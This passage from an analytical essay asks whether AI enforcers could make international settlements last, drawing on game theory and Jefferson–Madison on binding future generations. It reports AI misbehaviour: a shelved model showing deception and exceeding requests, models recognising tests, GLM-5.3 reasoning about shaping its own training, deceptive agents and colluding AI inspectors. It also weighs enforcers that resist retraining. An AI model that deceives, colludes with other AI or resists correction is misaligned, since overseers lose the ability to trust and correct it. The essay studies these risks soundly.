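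Hanson also doubts that one power would take over the world. He thinks MacAskill's argument requires a single AI to leap suddenly far ahead of everyone else, which he considers unlikely. Many immortal beings could go on competing with each other. This objection is weaker against an enforcer created by agreement than against lock-in by conquest, because rivals could create one while their power was roughly equal. MacAskill's later essay also argues that the leader would not need a sudden leap, because even a small lead could soon become decisive if AI development keeps accelerating.

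Another objection is to the word "forever", since Hanson expects any power that dominates Earth to face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years. *AGI and Lock-in* accepts that aliens are the most likely thing to upset an otherwise stable civilisation. Aliens aside, it considers it more likely than not that a society could last a trillion years. A limit of a billion years makes no practical difference to a political settlement between two countries.

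MacAskill wants institutions strong enough to prevent any group from locking in bad values, so that humanity has time to reflect. Hanson's most troubling objection is that a central power able to restrain everyone else could itself impose lasting values. He expects values to converge much faster under such a power than under open competition. *AGI and Lock-in* agrees that some of the methods for protecting open debate could also be used to entrench a particular doctrine. It suggests making an institution resistant to all but a few approved sources of change, such as voting, but someone could still capture the institution.

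### Could anyone vouch for an enforcer in 2026?

Evidence from 2026 bears most directly on the less certain premises of *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), that people can build loyal AI and keep it loyal. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic judged it very unlikely that it had failed to notice severe and pervasive misalignment in its models, meaning the pursuit of goals their developers did not intend. The company also acknowledged that a model's tendencies might change suddenly with scale, and that models might recognise tests more often than it believed.

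METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed a section of Anthropic's Risk Report in October, but on terms that rival states would probably reject. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied only on Anthropic's internal report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. They had less access than the company described in a later announcement about independent evaluators. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. METR made minor changes after the company's feedback but did not change its conclusions.

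Part of Anthropic's argument was that its models were unlikely to be very capable of acting covertly. This would offer little reassurance about a treaty enforcer, because an AI system that can defeat a state's army is dangerous if it has the wrong goals, even if it cannot hide what it is doing.

OpenAI decided in September not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Ray (2026) in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. Its head of safety systems said that the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what people had asked it to do without checking back. The decision shows that tests can catch a bad model before release, but also that a leading developer can train a model for wide use and still get behaviour it does not want. OpenAI could shelve its model, but two rivals that had already armed an enforcer might not be able to withdraw it.

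Tests are less informative when a model reasons about the test itself. In one OpenAI experiment, a model did this so elaborately that researchers struggled to tell whether it thought it was being evaluated. *AGI and Lock-in* expects testers to avoid this problem by being at least as capable as the system they test, so that they would notice any clue it could use to recognise a test. But the paper concedes that a disloyal system could behave well until it saw a signal that its testers cannot fake, such as the factors of a number too large for them to factorise. Testers would have to examine the system's internal workings to catch it.

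Even with perfectly realistic tests, testers would need to observe more than four million years of operation without a failure to be 95% confident that a system's yearly risk of failure is below the required 0.00007%. They could run a million copies for about five simulated years each, but the simulations would have to include whatever might cause a failure in reality. Showing only that the system is safer than a typical constitution would take about 80 failure-free years.

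Current methods fall well short of both standards. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that researchers have not agreed on how to test whether a more capable model would resist its human overseers or take power from them, and that the risk is hard to limit confidently to a given level even over a few months. *AGI and Lock-in* imagines a dominant institution with plenty of time and no competitors, so these shortcomings do not refute it. But rivals who wanted a machine-enforced settlement during a race to build AI would have to rely on the methods available at the time.

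### Locks that age

Many of the proposed enforcement devices also depend on cryptography. If someone learns to forge the digital signatures on Norland's chip licences, the chips will accept forged licences, even if the AI systems that monitor them stay loyal. Cryptography that has to work for centuries must resist attacks that nobody has yet invented.

Years of expert study do not guarantee that a signature method is safe. Rainbow, a method from 2005, became a finalist when the US standards agency, NIST, was choosing signatures meant to resist quantum computers. In 2022 the cryptographer Ward Beullens showed that an ordinary laptop could recover a secret key for one version of it in a weekend. NIST did not choose Rainbow, and in August 2024 it published ML-DSA, a signature standard based on different mathematical problems, called lattice problems.

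ML-DSA may prove stronger, but AI systems might find weaknesses that human experts have missed, so a settlement's designers should plan to replace its cryptography many times. If nobody can change the chips' rules, nobody can replace a broken signature method. But if the governments can replace it, they can use the same procedure to change the settlement, and so can an attacker who takes control of the procedure.

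### Passing the guarantee to a successor

The enforcer would also need replacing, because hardware wears out and an old AI system may be unable to monitor much more capable new ones. *AGI and Lock-in* notes that a dominant institution might have to use the best AI available or ban anything better. Norland and Westmark could try such a ban, but they would also have to enforce it on every other country.

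If the two states allowed AI to advance, each generation of AI would have to test the next and pass on its goal. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests making each new system only slightly more capable than the last and having many copies of the old system check each of the new one's decisions. Suppose the states replace their enforcer every two years, and each replacement has a 99% chance of preserving the goal. The chance of at least one failure would reach 50% after 69 replacements, or about 138 years. For the goal to have even odds of lasting a million years, each replacement could have no more than about a 1 in 720,000 chance of failing.

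Developers today do not try to control behaviour that far ahead. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* notes that OpenAI intends its specification of model behaviour to apply only "0-3 months ahead of the present", and that Anthropic expects to make important changes to its own document. The article argues that the behaviour developers choose now may nevertheless carry over to later models by default, which could make some features of AI surprisingly durable. But parties to a settlement need assurance that a particular clause will survive, and inheritance by default does not provide it.

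Succession also conflicts with the basic safety principle that people should be able to correct an AI system by retraining it or shutting it down. If Norland can retrain its treaty-following agents, Westmark has to trust whoever does the retraining. If the agents resist retraining, they will protect the treaty against a treacherous government, but they will also stop engineers from correcting any mistakes in their goals.

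Some current models already reason in ways that could lead to such resistance. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026) examined transcripts of GLM-5.3, a Chinese language model, for the safety organisation Apollo Research. They found that the model occasionally considered how its actions might influence its later training, although the tests did not mention training and the researchers had not tried to provoke this reasoning. For example, it sometimes reasoned that a bad action now could make similar actions more likely later.

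In these examples, GLM-5.3 seemed to believe that it was protecting goals its developers wanted. A treaty's drafters might welcome that in an enforcer, but a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to behave well during training so that it could keep those goals and pursue them afterwards. Højmark and Newman suspect that the habit came from training that taught the model to work out what would earn a reward. They did not show that GLM-5.3 had resisted correction, so the finding raises a concern about future systems but is not evidence that machines can already preserve a settlement.

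If both governments had to approve any correction to the enforcer, neither could corrupt it alone. But a government that benefited from an urgent fault could refuse to let engineers fix it.

### Who keeps a key?

The reassurance that Patell and Guest describe has to last only until the balance of power changes again, so the two governments may not need a nearly permanent enforcer. An enforcer that worked for twenty years could prevent a war even if it later failed. Its effects could also outlast the agreement, because the favoured side might use those years to acquire resources and keep them afterwards.

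A long-lasting settlement also does not have to bind everyone. *AGI and Lock-in* notes that an institution can be stable against everything except certain people's decisions. If Norland and Westmark can change their cap by signing together, the machines bind each government only when it acts alone. Citizens of both countries, and every other country the machines can reach, remain bound until both governments agree to a change.

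It therefore matters who holds the keys. Voters can transfer a key that belongs to an elected office by electing someone else, but they may never be able to transfer one that belongs to two named leaders whom future medicine keeps alive. Forethought points out that these leaders could change their minds at any time, but that nothing would force them to. Such a settlement would not count as locked in under the philosopher Toby Ord's definition, which requires that change be almost impossible. It could still count under the definition in *AGI and Lock-in* if everyone could predict that the leaders would never use their keys.

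People without a key could no longer end a settlement by persuading the army to stop defending it. They might still have some power if the founders had told the machines to protect regular elections, which the machines could enforce as strictly as a cap on chips.

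## Does the power to bind oneself lead to better bargains?

Suppose the machines work, and Norland and Westmark can each make promises the other will believe. If Fearon is right about why rivals fight, they should be able to reach deals that distrust now rules out. Decades of work by game theorists support this only in part. Binding commitments make good agreements possible, but also bad agreements and threats.

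### A program that cooperates with its copy

The standard model of distrust is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose Norland and Westmark must each decide once, without knowing the other's choice, whether to keep to their cap on AI chips. Each cell gives Norland's score, then Westmark's.

| | Westmark keeps the cap | Westmark exceeds it |
|---|---|---|
| **Norland keeps the cap** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Norland exceeds it** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

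If Westmark keeps the cap, Norland scores 5 by exceeding it and 3 by keeping it. If Westmark exceeds the cap, Norland scores 1 by doing the same and 0 by keeping it. Norland therefore does better by exceeding the cap whatever Westmark does. The same is true of Westmark, so both exceed the cap and score 1 each, when they could have scored 3 each by keeping it.

If Norland irrevocably committed itself to the cap whatever Westmark did, Westmark would exceed it and score 5. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) points out that a conditional commitment can solve the dilemma although an unconditional one cannot. Norland needs to make its commitment conditional on Westmark keeping the cap too. But when both sides choose at once, it is hard to say what such a promise means, because each choice depends on the other.

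In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) found a way around this. Each player delegates its decision to a computer program that can read the text of the other player's program before acting. Suppose both governments submit a program that keeps the cap if the other program's text is identical to its own, and otherwise exceeds it. The texts match, so both states keep the cap and score 3. If Norland submitted anything else, Westmark's program would exceed the cap and Norland would score 1 at most. Neither government can gain by replacing its program if the other keeps its own, so the pair is what Tennenholtz calls a program equilibrium. The programs avoid circular reasoning because they compare texts instead of predicting each other's behaviour.

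This solution breaks very easily. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* notes that somebody might write a slightly different version of the same program. Two versions that differed by one comma would treat each other as cheats. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) discusses a more tolerant program, which cooperates if it can find a proof, below a set length, that the other program will cooperate with it. Andrew Critch and colleagues showed in 2022 that two such programs cooperate if the permitted proofs are long enough, even though each program's choice depends on the other's.

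### Good and bad outcomes both become stable

*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) extended the idea from programs to any device that makes one player's action depend on the other player's device. In one example, a divorcing couple can each hire a lawyer. Tough lawyers always fight, while flexible lawyers cooperate with other flexible lawyers and fight everyone else. If both spouses hire flexible lawyers, neither can gain by switching to a tough one, so they reach a friendly settlement even though they negotiate only once.

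The theorem states that every two-player game with a finite number of options has a set of voluntary commitment devices that can make a very wide range of outcomes stable. The only condition is that each player must get at least as much as it could secure against an opponent trying to keep that player's score as low as possible. In the game about the cap, that minimum is 1.

Both states keeping the cap meets this condition, but so do much less equal deals. Suppose the governments' programs flip a coin. On heads both states keep the cap, and on tails only Westmark does. Norland scores 4 on average and Westmark 1.5. If Westmark submitted any other program, Norland's would always exceed the cap and Westmark would get no more than 1, so Westmark has no reason to change. The governments can flip the coin without a neutral party. Each secretly chooses 1 or 2, and matching numbers count as heads.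 As long as one side chooses at random, the other cannot influence the result.

The outcome in which both states exceed the cap also remains stable. If Westmark submits a program that always exceeds it, Norland can do no better than submit the same program. Commitment devices therefore remove an obstacle to agreement without determining what the parties will agree on. Kalai and colleagues compare the problem to an estate agent's office with many possible contracts, where a sale goes through only if buyer and seller sign the same one. In practice the buyer and seller would talk first, and the better bargainer would probably get more favourable terms.

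Conditional promises can also contradict each other. If two shops each advertise a price $50 below the other's, no pair of prices can satisfy both advertisements. The theorem avoids this by allowing only devices that always lead to a definite outcome. It shows what is mathematically possible, and Kalai and colleagues leave open whether real devices could work this way.

### What AI agents do with contracts

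*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents would use such devices. It had six AI models play four games in which selfish choices leave everyone worse off, and told each model to maximise its own points. In some versions, the models could sign contracts that transferred points between players depending on what they did. Each model proposed a contract, the models voted on the proposals, and each player then decided whether to accept the winning contract.

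A good contract makes cooperation the self-interested choice. In the study's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players get 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Suppose a contract makes a lone defector pay the other player 2. Defecting against a cooperator then yields 1 instead of 3, and cooperating with a defector yields 2 instead of 0, so each player does better by cooperating, whatever the other does.

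The researchers measured how much of the possible gain from cooperation the models achieved. They also simulated what would happen if users gradually switched to the models that scored best.

| Arrangement | Share of the gain achieved | After users switched |
|---|---|---|
| No device | 7% | 2% |
| Changing partners, with records of past behaviour | 23–32% | Not measured |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 59% | 99% |
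| A mediator who acts for those who delegate to it | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

In theory, all four devices could have supported full cooperation. Contracts may have done best partly because one well-designed proposal was often enough for the whole group. But the models did not share the gains from contracts equally. A version of Gemini 3 Flash earned 114% of what it would have got from full cooperation, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 earned 56%. Tewolde and colleagues remark that Claude was sometimes "overly nice".

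Agents that can read each other's code have had more mixed results. According to *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026), analysing an opponent's program proved so unreliable in a 2013 tournament that the top finishers ignored it. Language models are much better at this. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) asked models whether each of 239 programs would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model was correct on about 88% of them.

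They then had agents running on the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other and revise them after seeing the opponent's previous program. Some agents were told to avoid exploiting others, some to deceive where that paid off, and some only to maximise their score. In a simulation of long-run competition in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones. In a more complicated game about collecting coins, the score-maximisers displaced both. After the first round, the agents' programs relied less on reading the opponent's code and more on the opponent's past behaviour.

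These experiments show that AI agents can use commitment devices when somebody else supplies them. Tewolde and colleagues enforced every contract themselves, at no cost to the players, and everyone knew the payoffs. States would have to build the enforcer, and they hide their strengths and intentions. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* observes that earlier theory had neglected private information of this kind. The simulated switching also has no close equivalent in diplomacy, because states that bargain badly are not replaced by better bargainers.

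Reading Norland's code would help Westmark only if Norland actually ran that code. *Conditional Recall* (2025) notes that a player may change its program after the inspection, and *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) notes that revealing one's strategy or source code may be impractical. Westmark would therefore still need the inspections and secure hardware that a treaty requires.

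Partial information may be enough for some cooperation. In experiments by Duclaux and colleagues, programs could sustain more cooperation the more they could learn about each other. The researchers see this as a danger, because cooperation in their Prisoner's Dilemma represents collusion between AI systems that are supposed to check each other. If Norland and Westmark each built an AI inspector, the openness that helped the governments trust each other might also help the inspectors collude against both governments.

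### Deals that depend on not knowing who will win

Moorhouse argues in *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* that some good deals will never happen if humanity puts off binding decisions about the long-term future until it understands more, as many people think it should. A homeowner and an insurer can both gain from a policy only before lightning strikes the house. Two great powers can likewise insure each other against losing a race for advanced AI only while neither knows who will win.

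In Moorhouse's example, the United States and China each have an even chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage. The winner will control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. Both governments value every tenfold increase in resources equally, so their values can be put on a base-10 logarithmic scale, where 10,000 units are worth 4 and 1 unit is worth 0. The race is therefore worth 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 0 = 2 to each government, the same as a guaranteed 100 units. An even split would give each of them 5,000 units.

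If the United States has a chance p of winning, the race is worth 4p to it. An even split is worth log₁₀(5,000), or about 3.7, so it prefers the split only if p is below about 92%. China's chance is 1 − p, so China prefers the split only if p is above about 8%. Outside that range, the likely winner would rather race than accept half.

Some deal is still better than a race for both sides, but its terms become very unequal.

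| US chance of winning | Least the US would accept | Least China would accept | Left to bargain over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 80% | 1,585 | 6.3 | 8,409 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,688 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

The last column is the surplus, which is what remains after each side has received just enough to make it indifferent between the deal and the race. Suppose the odds are even today, but next year's news will give one side or the other a 90% chance of winning. The surplus will then fall from 9,800 to 6,016, whichever side gains the advantage. Moorhouse proves that the expected surplus never rises with waiting, provided both sides share the same estimate of the odds and update it rationally. A side that is already ahead may still want to hold out for better terms, but its rival can offer it a larger share now, drawn from the surplus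 that delay would destroy.

The calculation depends heavily on how cautious the governments are. If each valued resources in direct proportion to their amount, an even chance of 10,000 would be worth 5,000.5 units, and both would narrowly reject the even split. If they valued resources by the square root of the amount, a milder form of caution, both would accept an even split only if each had a chance of winning between about 30% and 70%. A government that mainly wants its country to survive may well be as cautious as Moorhouse assumes, but one that wants to spread its ideology as widely as possible may not be.

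The two sides must also roughly agree about the odds of winning. If each believed it had a 95% chance, each would demand at least 6,310 units, and there are only 10,000 to share. A perfect enforcer would not help them, because no division would satisfy both. Such disagreement is the other cause of war that Fearon identified, and rivals make it worse when they conceal their AI progress from each other.

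Parties can also make deals before they know how much there will be to divide. Moorhouse imagines two people, Annie and Bob, who have an equal chance of receiving 100 units each or 10 units each. Bob is cautious and Annie does not mind risk. Bob promises Annie 30 units if they receive 100 each, and she promises him 8 if they receive 10 each. Annie's average rises from 55 to 66. Bob will have either 70 or 18, and he values that gamble as much as a guaranteed 35.5, compared with 31.6 without the deal. A cautious state and a bolder one could make a similar deal over the uncertain wealth that AI may bring.

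### Threats and the race to commit

The folk theorem's baseline for a deal is what each party could secure against a hostile opponent, which may be much less than that party would get with no deal. If Westmark could also attack in the game about the cap, an attack would leave Norland with −6 whatever Norland did, and Westmark with −4. Westmark's leaders would not carry out an attack that hurt their own side so much, but they could delegate it to a machine, as they could with retaliation.

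Suppose the machine exceeds the cap if Norland keeps to it and attacks if Norland exceeds it. Norland scores 0 by keeping to the cap and −6 by exceeding it, so it keeps to the cap, and Westmark scores 5. Norland would have scored 1 if neither side had been able to bind itself. Westmark could use the same machine to deter a breach or to extort a concession, depending only on what triggers the attack.

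Leskelä, in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, agrees that commitment makes threats more feasible but thinks promises may be easier to make credible. Verifying a complicated commitment takes work from both sides. A state that expects to gain from a promise will inspect the mechanism behind it, whereas the target of a threat can refuse to look. A kidnapper could hardly get a lawyer to draw up an enforceable contract to kill the hostages, and rivals who jointly built an AI system to verify commitments might likewise instruct it not to certify extortion.

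Leskelä makes an exception for simple automatic devices. A sensor wired to a weapon is easy to understand, and it is better suited to making a destructive threat than to enforcing a detailed agreement about trade or computing power. This suggests that if crude devices arrive before reliable inspection, parties may be able to commit to threats before they can commit to detailed agreements.

The power to commit can also harm both sides when they rush to use it. The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo called this the commitment races problem in 2019. If the first party to bind itself can force the other to adapt, each has a reason to commit as early as possible, perhaps before it has thought carefully or learned what the other is doing.

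Suppose Norland and Westmark are dividing 100 units. If neither commits in advance, they settle on 50 each. If only one irrevocably commits to taking 80, the other accepts 20. If both commit, they fight and each loses 40.

| | Westmark waits | Westmark commits |
|---|---|---|
| **Norland waits** | 50, 50 | 20, 80 |
| **Norland commits** | 80, 20 | −40, −40 |

Norland expects to gain by committing whenever it thinks the chance that Westmark will commit is below one in three. In one equilibrium, each commits with a probability of one in three. They then fight one time in nine, and each averages 40 units, instead of the 50 each would get if neither could commit. Schelling's house buyer would have run the same risk if the seller had made a similar bet.

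Tennenholtz's programs avoid this because each can read the other before either acts. Rivals could try to do the same by agreeing that no commitment takes effect until both have seen and signed it. But they would have to reach that agreement before either had secretly bound itself, and a government that had already done so might not want to admit it.

Even without threats, the terms of a deal depend on how strong each party is when they sign. Suppose the United States and China divide the surplus in Moorhouse's example equally. If each is equally likely to win, each gets 5,000 units. If the United States has a 90% chance of winning, it gets 3,981 plus half of the 6,016-unit surplus, or about 6,990. The prospect of a settlement therefore gives each side a reason to race for a better position before signing.

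### Settle now or wait?

Moorhouse takes the case for waiting seriously. People who sign too early may later see that they reasoned badly, even given what they could have known at the time. In the 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and knew little about shares, so they sold their vouchers almost immediately for very little, and a few insiders became extremely rich. Governments that divide the resources of space before they understand what those resources are worth could make a similar mistake, with less chance of recovering from it.

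Waiting would also allow time to test the enforcement machinery. The earliest deals offer the largest expected surplus, but they would rely on the least proven methods. A record of keeping small agreements would not fully solve this problem because, as Leskelä points out, a party that plans to cheat when the stakes are high has every reason to be honest until then.

But a loser has little left to bargain with once the race is over. Moorhouse also argues that a shared future would be better for humanity than one controlled by a single power, because people could compare two systems and perhaps leave one for the other. Moorhouse considers power-sharing between major states the most promising of the paper's deals but the hardest to achieve.

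Several readers of the forum post *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (Forethought and finm, 2026), which summarises the paper, questioned what the powers should agree on. OscarD worried that two rival blocs spreading into space might fight, threaten each other or waste resources competing, and would rather the United States and China jointly built one superintelligence and gave each country some influence over it. They might even let it work out for itself what is right. Each government presumably expects honest reflection to support its own values, so both could accept such a deal, but at least one of them would probably be disappointed.

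Michael Dickens replied that if the two countries could cooperate this closely, they should agree not to build superintelligence until there was broad agreement that doing so was safe. This would preserve the uncertainty that makes a fair division possible, because neither side would win in the meantime. It would also give both sides more time to learn, which makes the choice between settling early and waiting less stark. But the pause would be an early agreement too, and someone would have to enforce it.

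Owen Cotton-Barratt doubted that anyone had explored more than a small part of the range of possible deals, and expected wise ones to look quite different from Moorhouse's. Cotton-Barratt suggested that the parties settle only the general principles of a deal and trust wiser people in the future to interpret them fairly. This would reduce the risk of locking in a mistake. However, it would give the residual right of control to whoever interpreted the principles, and a state that expected to lose the race would want to know who that would be.

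On Moorhouse's numbers, a fairly small promise could secure most of the benefit. Suppose the United States and China are equally likely to win the race, and agree only that the winner will leave the loser 1,000 of the 10,000 units. Each then has an even chance of getting 9,000 or 1,000, which on Moorhouse's assumptions is worth as much as a guaranteed 3,000. Without a deal the race is worth 100, and an even split is worth 5,000. The winner would also gain only 1,000 units by breaking this promise, compared with 5,000 by breaking an even split. The two governments could make such a promise now and leave most other questions to people who will know more. However, the loser would still depend on an enforcer that the winner could not overpower.

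## May one generation bind the next?

Most of the people who would live under a lasting settlement cannot take part in negotiating it. If Norland and Westmark fix their shares of computing power for a century, nearly everyone alive at the end will have been born after the signing. In 1789 Thomas Jefferson asked James Madison whether one generation has a right to bind another. Rubenfeld (1998), in *The Moment and the Millennium*, finds much the same idea in Adam Smith's lectures of the 1760s, although Jefferson thought nobody had yet asked the question. Jefferson went further than most by calculating how long a law may last.

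### Jefferson's nineteen years

Jefferson wrote *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison* while he was the American minister in Paris, where revolutionaries were drafting a constitution. He began with the principle that the earth "belongs in usufruct to the living". Usufruct is the right to use something and enjoy what it produces without using it up. He argued that a landowner's rights end at death, so by natural right he cannot oblige whoever comes next to pay his debts. If he could, he might spend several generations' income in his own lifetime. Jefferson held that a generation has no more rights than its members, so it cannot pass on debts either, and he applied the same reasoning to laws.

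To find the time limit, Jefferson first imagined a generation whose members all turn 21 on the same day and all die 34 years later. At 21 they could bind themselves for 34 years, but at 54 for only one. Real generations overlap, so he looked for a single term that would end once most of the adults alive at the start had died. From a table of 23,994 deaths compiled by the French naturalist Buffon, he calculated that a society with that many births a year would always contain 348,417 people over 21, and that half of the adults alive at any moment would be dead in 18 years and 8 months. He rounded this up to 19 years and wrote that enforcing a law for longer "is an act of force, and not of right". The median lifespan of national constitutions is also 19 years.

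Jefferson expected the objection that the living can always repeal a law they dislike. He answered that the power to repeal a law is not as good as an expiry date, because the people cannot easily assemble, their representation is unequal, their representatives are sometimes corrupt, and factions can block a repeal that most people want. With an expiry date, the law's supporters have to overcome these obstacles to keep it, rather than its opponents having to overcome them to end it.

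By his own figures, the plan would leave about half of all adults, just before each vote, living under laws they had never voted on. The number of adults stays constant at 348,417, so by the time half of the original adults have died, about 174,000 newcomers have replaced them. Agmon (2016), in *Could Present Laws Legitimately Bind Future Generations?*, calls such people a "lost generation". Voting every four years would make this group much smaller, but the country would have to reopen its whole legal order each time.

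### Madison's reply

Madison admired the idea but doubted that a country could live by it. In *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, he argues that nature gives the living a title only to the earth in its natural state. They also inherit improvements made by the dead, and they owe something in return. Repelling an invasion, for example, spares later generations from conquest, so it is fair to ask them to help repay the debt that paid for it. Madison insisted, however, that the burdens passed on must not exceed the benefits.

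Madison's reasoning justifies debts better than it justifies constitutions. If a generation borrows 100 to build a sea wall that saves its successors 150, the successors can repay the loan and still be 50 better off. But building the wall does not entitle the first generation to choose its successors' religion. A peace settlement is partly like the wall, since later generations inherit the peace. By the same reasoning, they might owe respect to the terms the peace depends on, but not to the other terms.

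Madison also feared that if nobody renewed the constitution by the nineteenth year, the country would have no lawful government. Most property rights depend on ordinary laws, which would lapse too, so property would lose value as the deadline approached, and people would fight over whether to restore the old rules or write new ones. A deadline could be even worse for two recent enemies, because each would have reason to rearm before it.

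Agmon reports that the philosopher Michael Otsuka thinks such fears are exaggerated. Parliaments in Britain and Israel can change the constitution by a simple majority, yet they seldom make major changes. But British laws stay in force when Parliament does nothing, whereas laws under Jefferson's proposal would lapse.

Madison thought these problems could be avoided only through tacit assent, under which people are presumed to accept an established law unless they express dissent. He thought even majority rule depends on it, because a majority can bind a minority only if everyone is presumed to have agreed to majority rule. Without tacit assent, each person would have to agree to it on coming of age. Still, he would have liked the United States to proclaim Jefferson's principle, to restrain the living from imposing unjust burdens on later generations.

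### Is obeying an old rule a form of self-government?

Some modern writers deny that an old constitution takes anything away from the living. Holmes (1988), in *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*, asks how government by consent can be compatible with a constitutional convention that pre-empted later consent. His answer, as Kis (2009) summarises it in *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited*, is that people cannot decide anything together until they have settled on a procedure. If the procedure were open to challenge at every vote, the losers would always demand a different one. Founders who make the procedure hard to change therefore enable their successors to act together.

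The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron replies that this argument defends only procedures. A voting rule does not exclude any particular result, but a bill of rights enforced by judges does. Its defenders often compare it to the ropes that held Ulysses, but Waldron thinks the comparison fails. Ulysses knew that the Sirens would deprive him of his reason. When a later majority disagrees with the founders about rights, both sides are usually sane and sincere, and there is no reason to treat the founders' opinion as the people's real will. Ulysses also gave his crew exact orders, while judges have to interpret abstract principles for themselves. Waldron suggests that a compulsory delay would be enough to guard against a brief public panic.

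Kis accepts both differences but not the conclusion. Elected representatives also use their own judgment, and most citizens may disagree with them, yet Waldron considers their laws a form of self-government. Kis argues that rational people can have good reason to commit to whichever procedure is more likely to produce correct decisions, even when they disagree about particular ones. But they must keep adequate control over whoever they authorise to carry it out.

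Machine enforcement weakens Waldron's objection about judges' independence, at least until the parties need an AI system to interpret a vague term. A chip that applies a numerical cap is more like Ulysses's crew than a court is, because it follows an exact order and interprets nothing. But machine enforcement strengthens his objection about disagreement, because a later majority that disagrees with a court can hope for new judges, whereas a chip has no judges to replace. An enforcer that nobody can correct or recall also fails Kis's test of control.

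Rubenfeld rejects the assumption that self-government means rule by the people's present will. He argues that nobody can achieve self-government in a single moment, and that a nation governs itself by making commitments and keeping them over time, even when the current majority would rather not. In his account, a constitutional right typically begins as a decision that some evil, such as slavery, must never happen again. The ban on that evil stays fixed, and later generations work out what else the right covers.

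This account fits a national constitution better than a deal between rivals, because it needs a people that can regard the promise as its own. That is difficult even within one country. Bertram (2004), in *If the past is another country, how about a declaration of independence?*, points out that some Americans may be descended from slaves, who could not take part in making the Constitution. Rothwell (2025) argues in a doctoral dissertation that both sides of the debate wrongly assume a real commitment must be self-imposed. If Rothwell is right, defenders of old constitutions need not show that the founders and the living are one people, but they must still explain why the living should obey.

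Rubenfeld concedes that judges may distort a commitment, and that a people may change so much that it no longer recognises the commitment. He calls these "necessary vulnerabilities" of the struggle for political freedom. An enforcer that nobody could override would remove the second vulnerability perversely, by making the nation keep a promise it no longer recognised. It would be odd to call that self-government.

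### Free consent and the last word

Otsuka, in *Libertarianism without inequality*, instead defends the view that a government is legitimate only if each person it governs freely consents. John Locke had argued that people consent tacitly by staying in a country. David Hume objected that a poor peasant who speaks no foreign language has no real choice about staying. Otsuka's answer is to make the choice real, which would require resources equal enough for anyone to afford to move, a good range of societies to choose from, and an international body to oversee their borders and the distribution of resources.

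No existing country meets these conditions, and Agmon notes that a world that met them would not need Jefferson's votes, since staying would already show consent. If a settlement were enforced worldwide, staying would not show consent even in Otsuka's ideal world, because people who disliked the settlement would have nowhere else to go.

Agmon also uses Madison's point about majorities against Jefferson. An outvoted citizen has not consented to the result unless she first agreed to be bound by the vote, so a vote every 19 years would not produce government by consent. Nearly all governments therefore fail a strict test of consent, however old or new their constitutions are. Bertram suggests that some readers will see this as a reason to look for another basis for political authority.

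The philosopher Axel Gosseries (2025) argues in *Sovereignty across living generations* that people should have power over decisions roughly in proportion to how much the decisions affect them. If today's decisions cannot affect the dead, the dead should have no say in them. An inherited constitution may contain excellent rules, but the living have no duty to obey it just because their predecessors adopted it.

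Alessandro Ferrara, whom Gosseries is answering, imagines six successive generations each overhauling their country's basic institutions. He thinks such a country would hardly have a constitution. Gosseries agrees that constant upheaval could be harmful, but he sees the harm as instability, not as a wrong done to earlier generations. The living may therefore have good reason to follow inherited amendment rules, provided they value stability more than the change they want. They can make that comparison only if they can act on the answer.

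### When nobody could have refused

Madison inferred assent from the absence of dissent. That is reasonable only if people who objected would probably have done something about it. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that most people accept an inherited rule or reject it, and that if they rejected it, there is an 80% chance they would by now have repealed, ignored or overthrown it. The rule's survival then raises the chance that they accept it from 50% to about 83% (0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2)). If machines enforce the rule and nobody can stop them, it would be in force either way, so the chance remains 50%.

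The survival of an ordinary constitution is only weak evidence that people want it, since amendment is often hard and rebellion is dangerous. Gosseries (2008), in *Constitutions and Future Generations*, asks why a generation cannot dismiss an inherited constitution as it would dismiss a foreign country that tried to legislate for it. Today a generation usually can, despite the difficulty and danger, so its decision not to is still some evidence of what it wants.

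A machine-enforced settlement could leave people free to criticise it, and surveys or advisory votes could then show whether they approved of it. But their approval would not amount to consent. Locke described a man who is carried, asleep, into a locked room with somebody he longs to see. He is glad of the company and stays willingly, but he has not given anyone permission to keep him there, because they would have kept him anyway. People living under a popular settlement that nobody could leave would be in the same position. Its founders could defend it as fair or beneficial, but they could not claim that the living had agreed to it.

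### What if someone worse would bind them?

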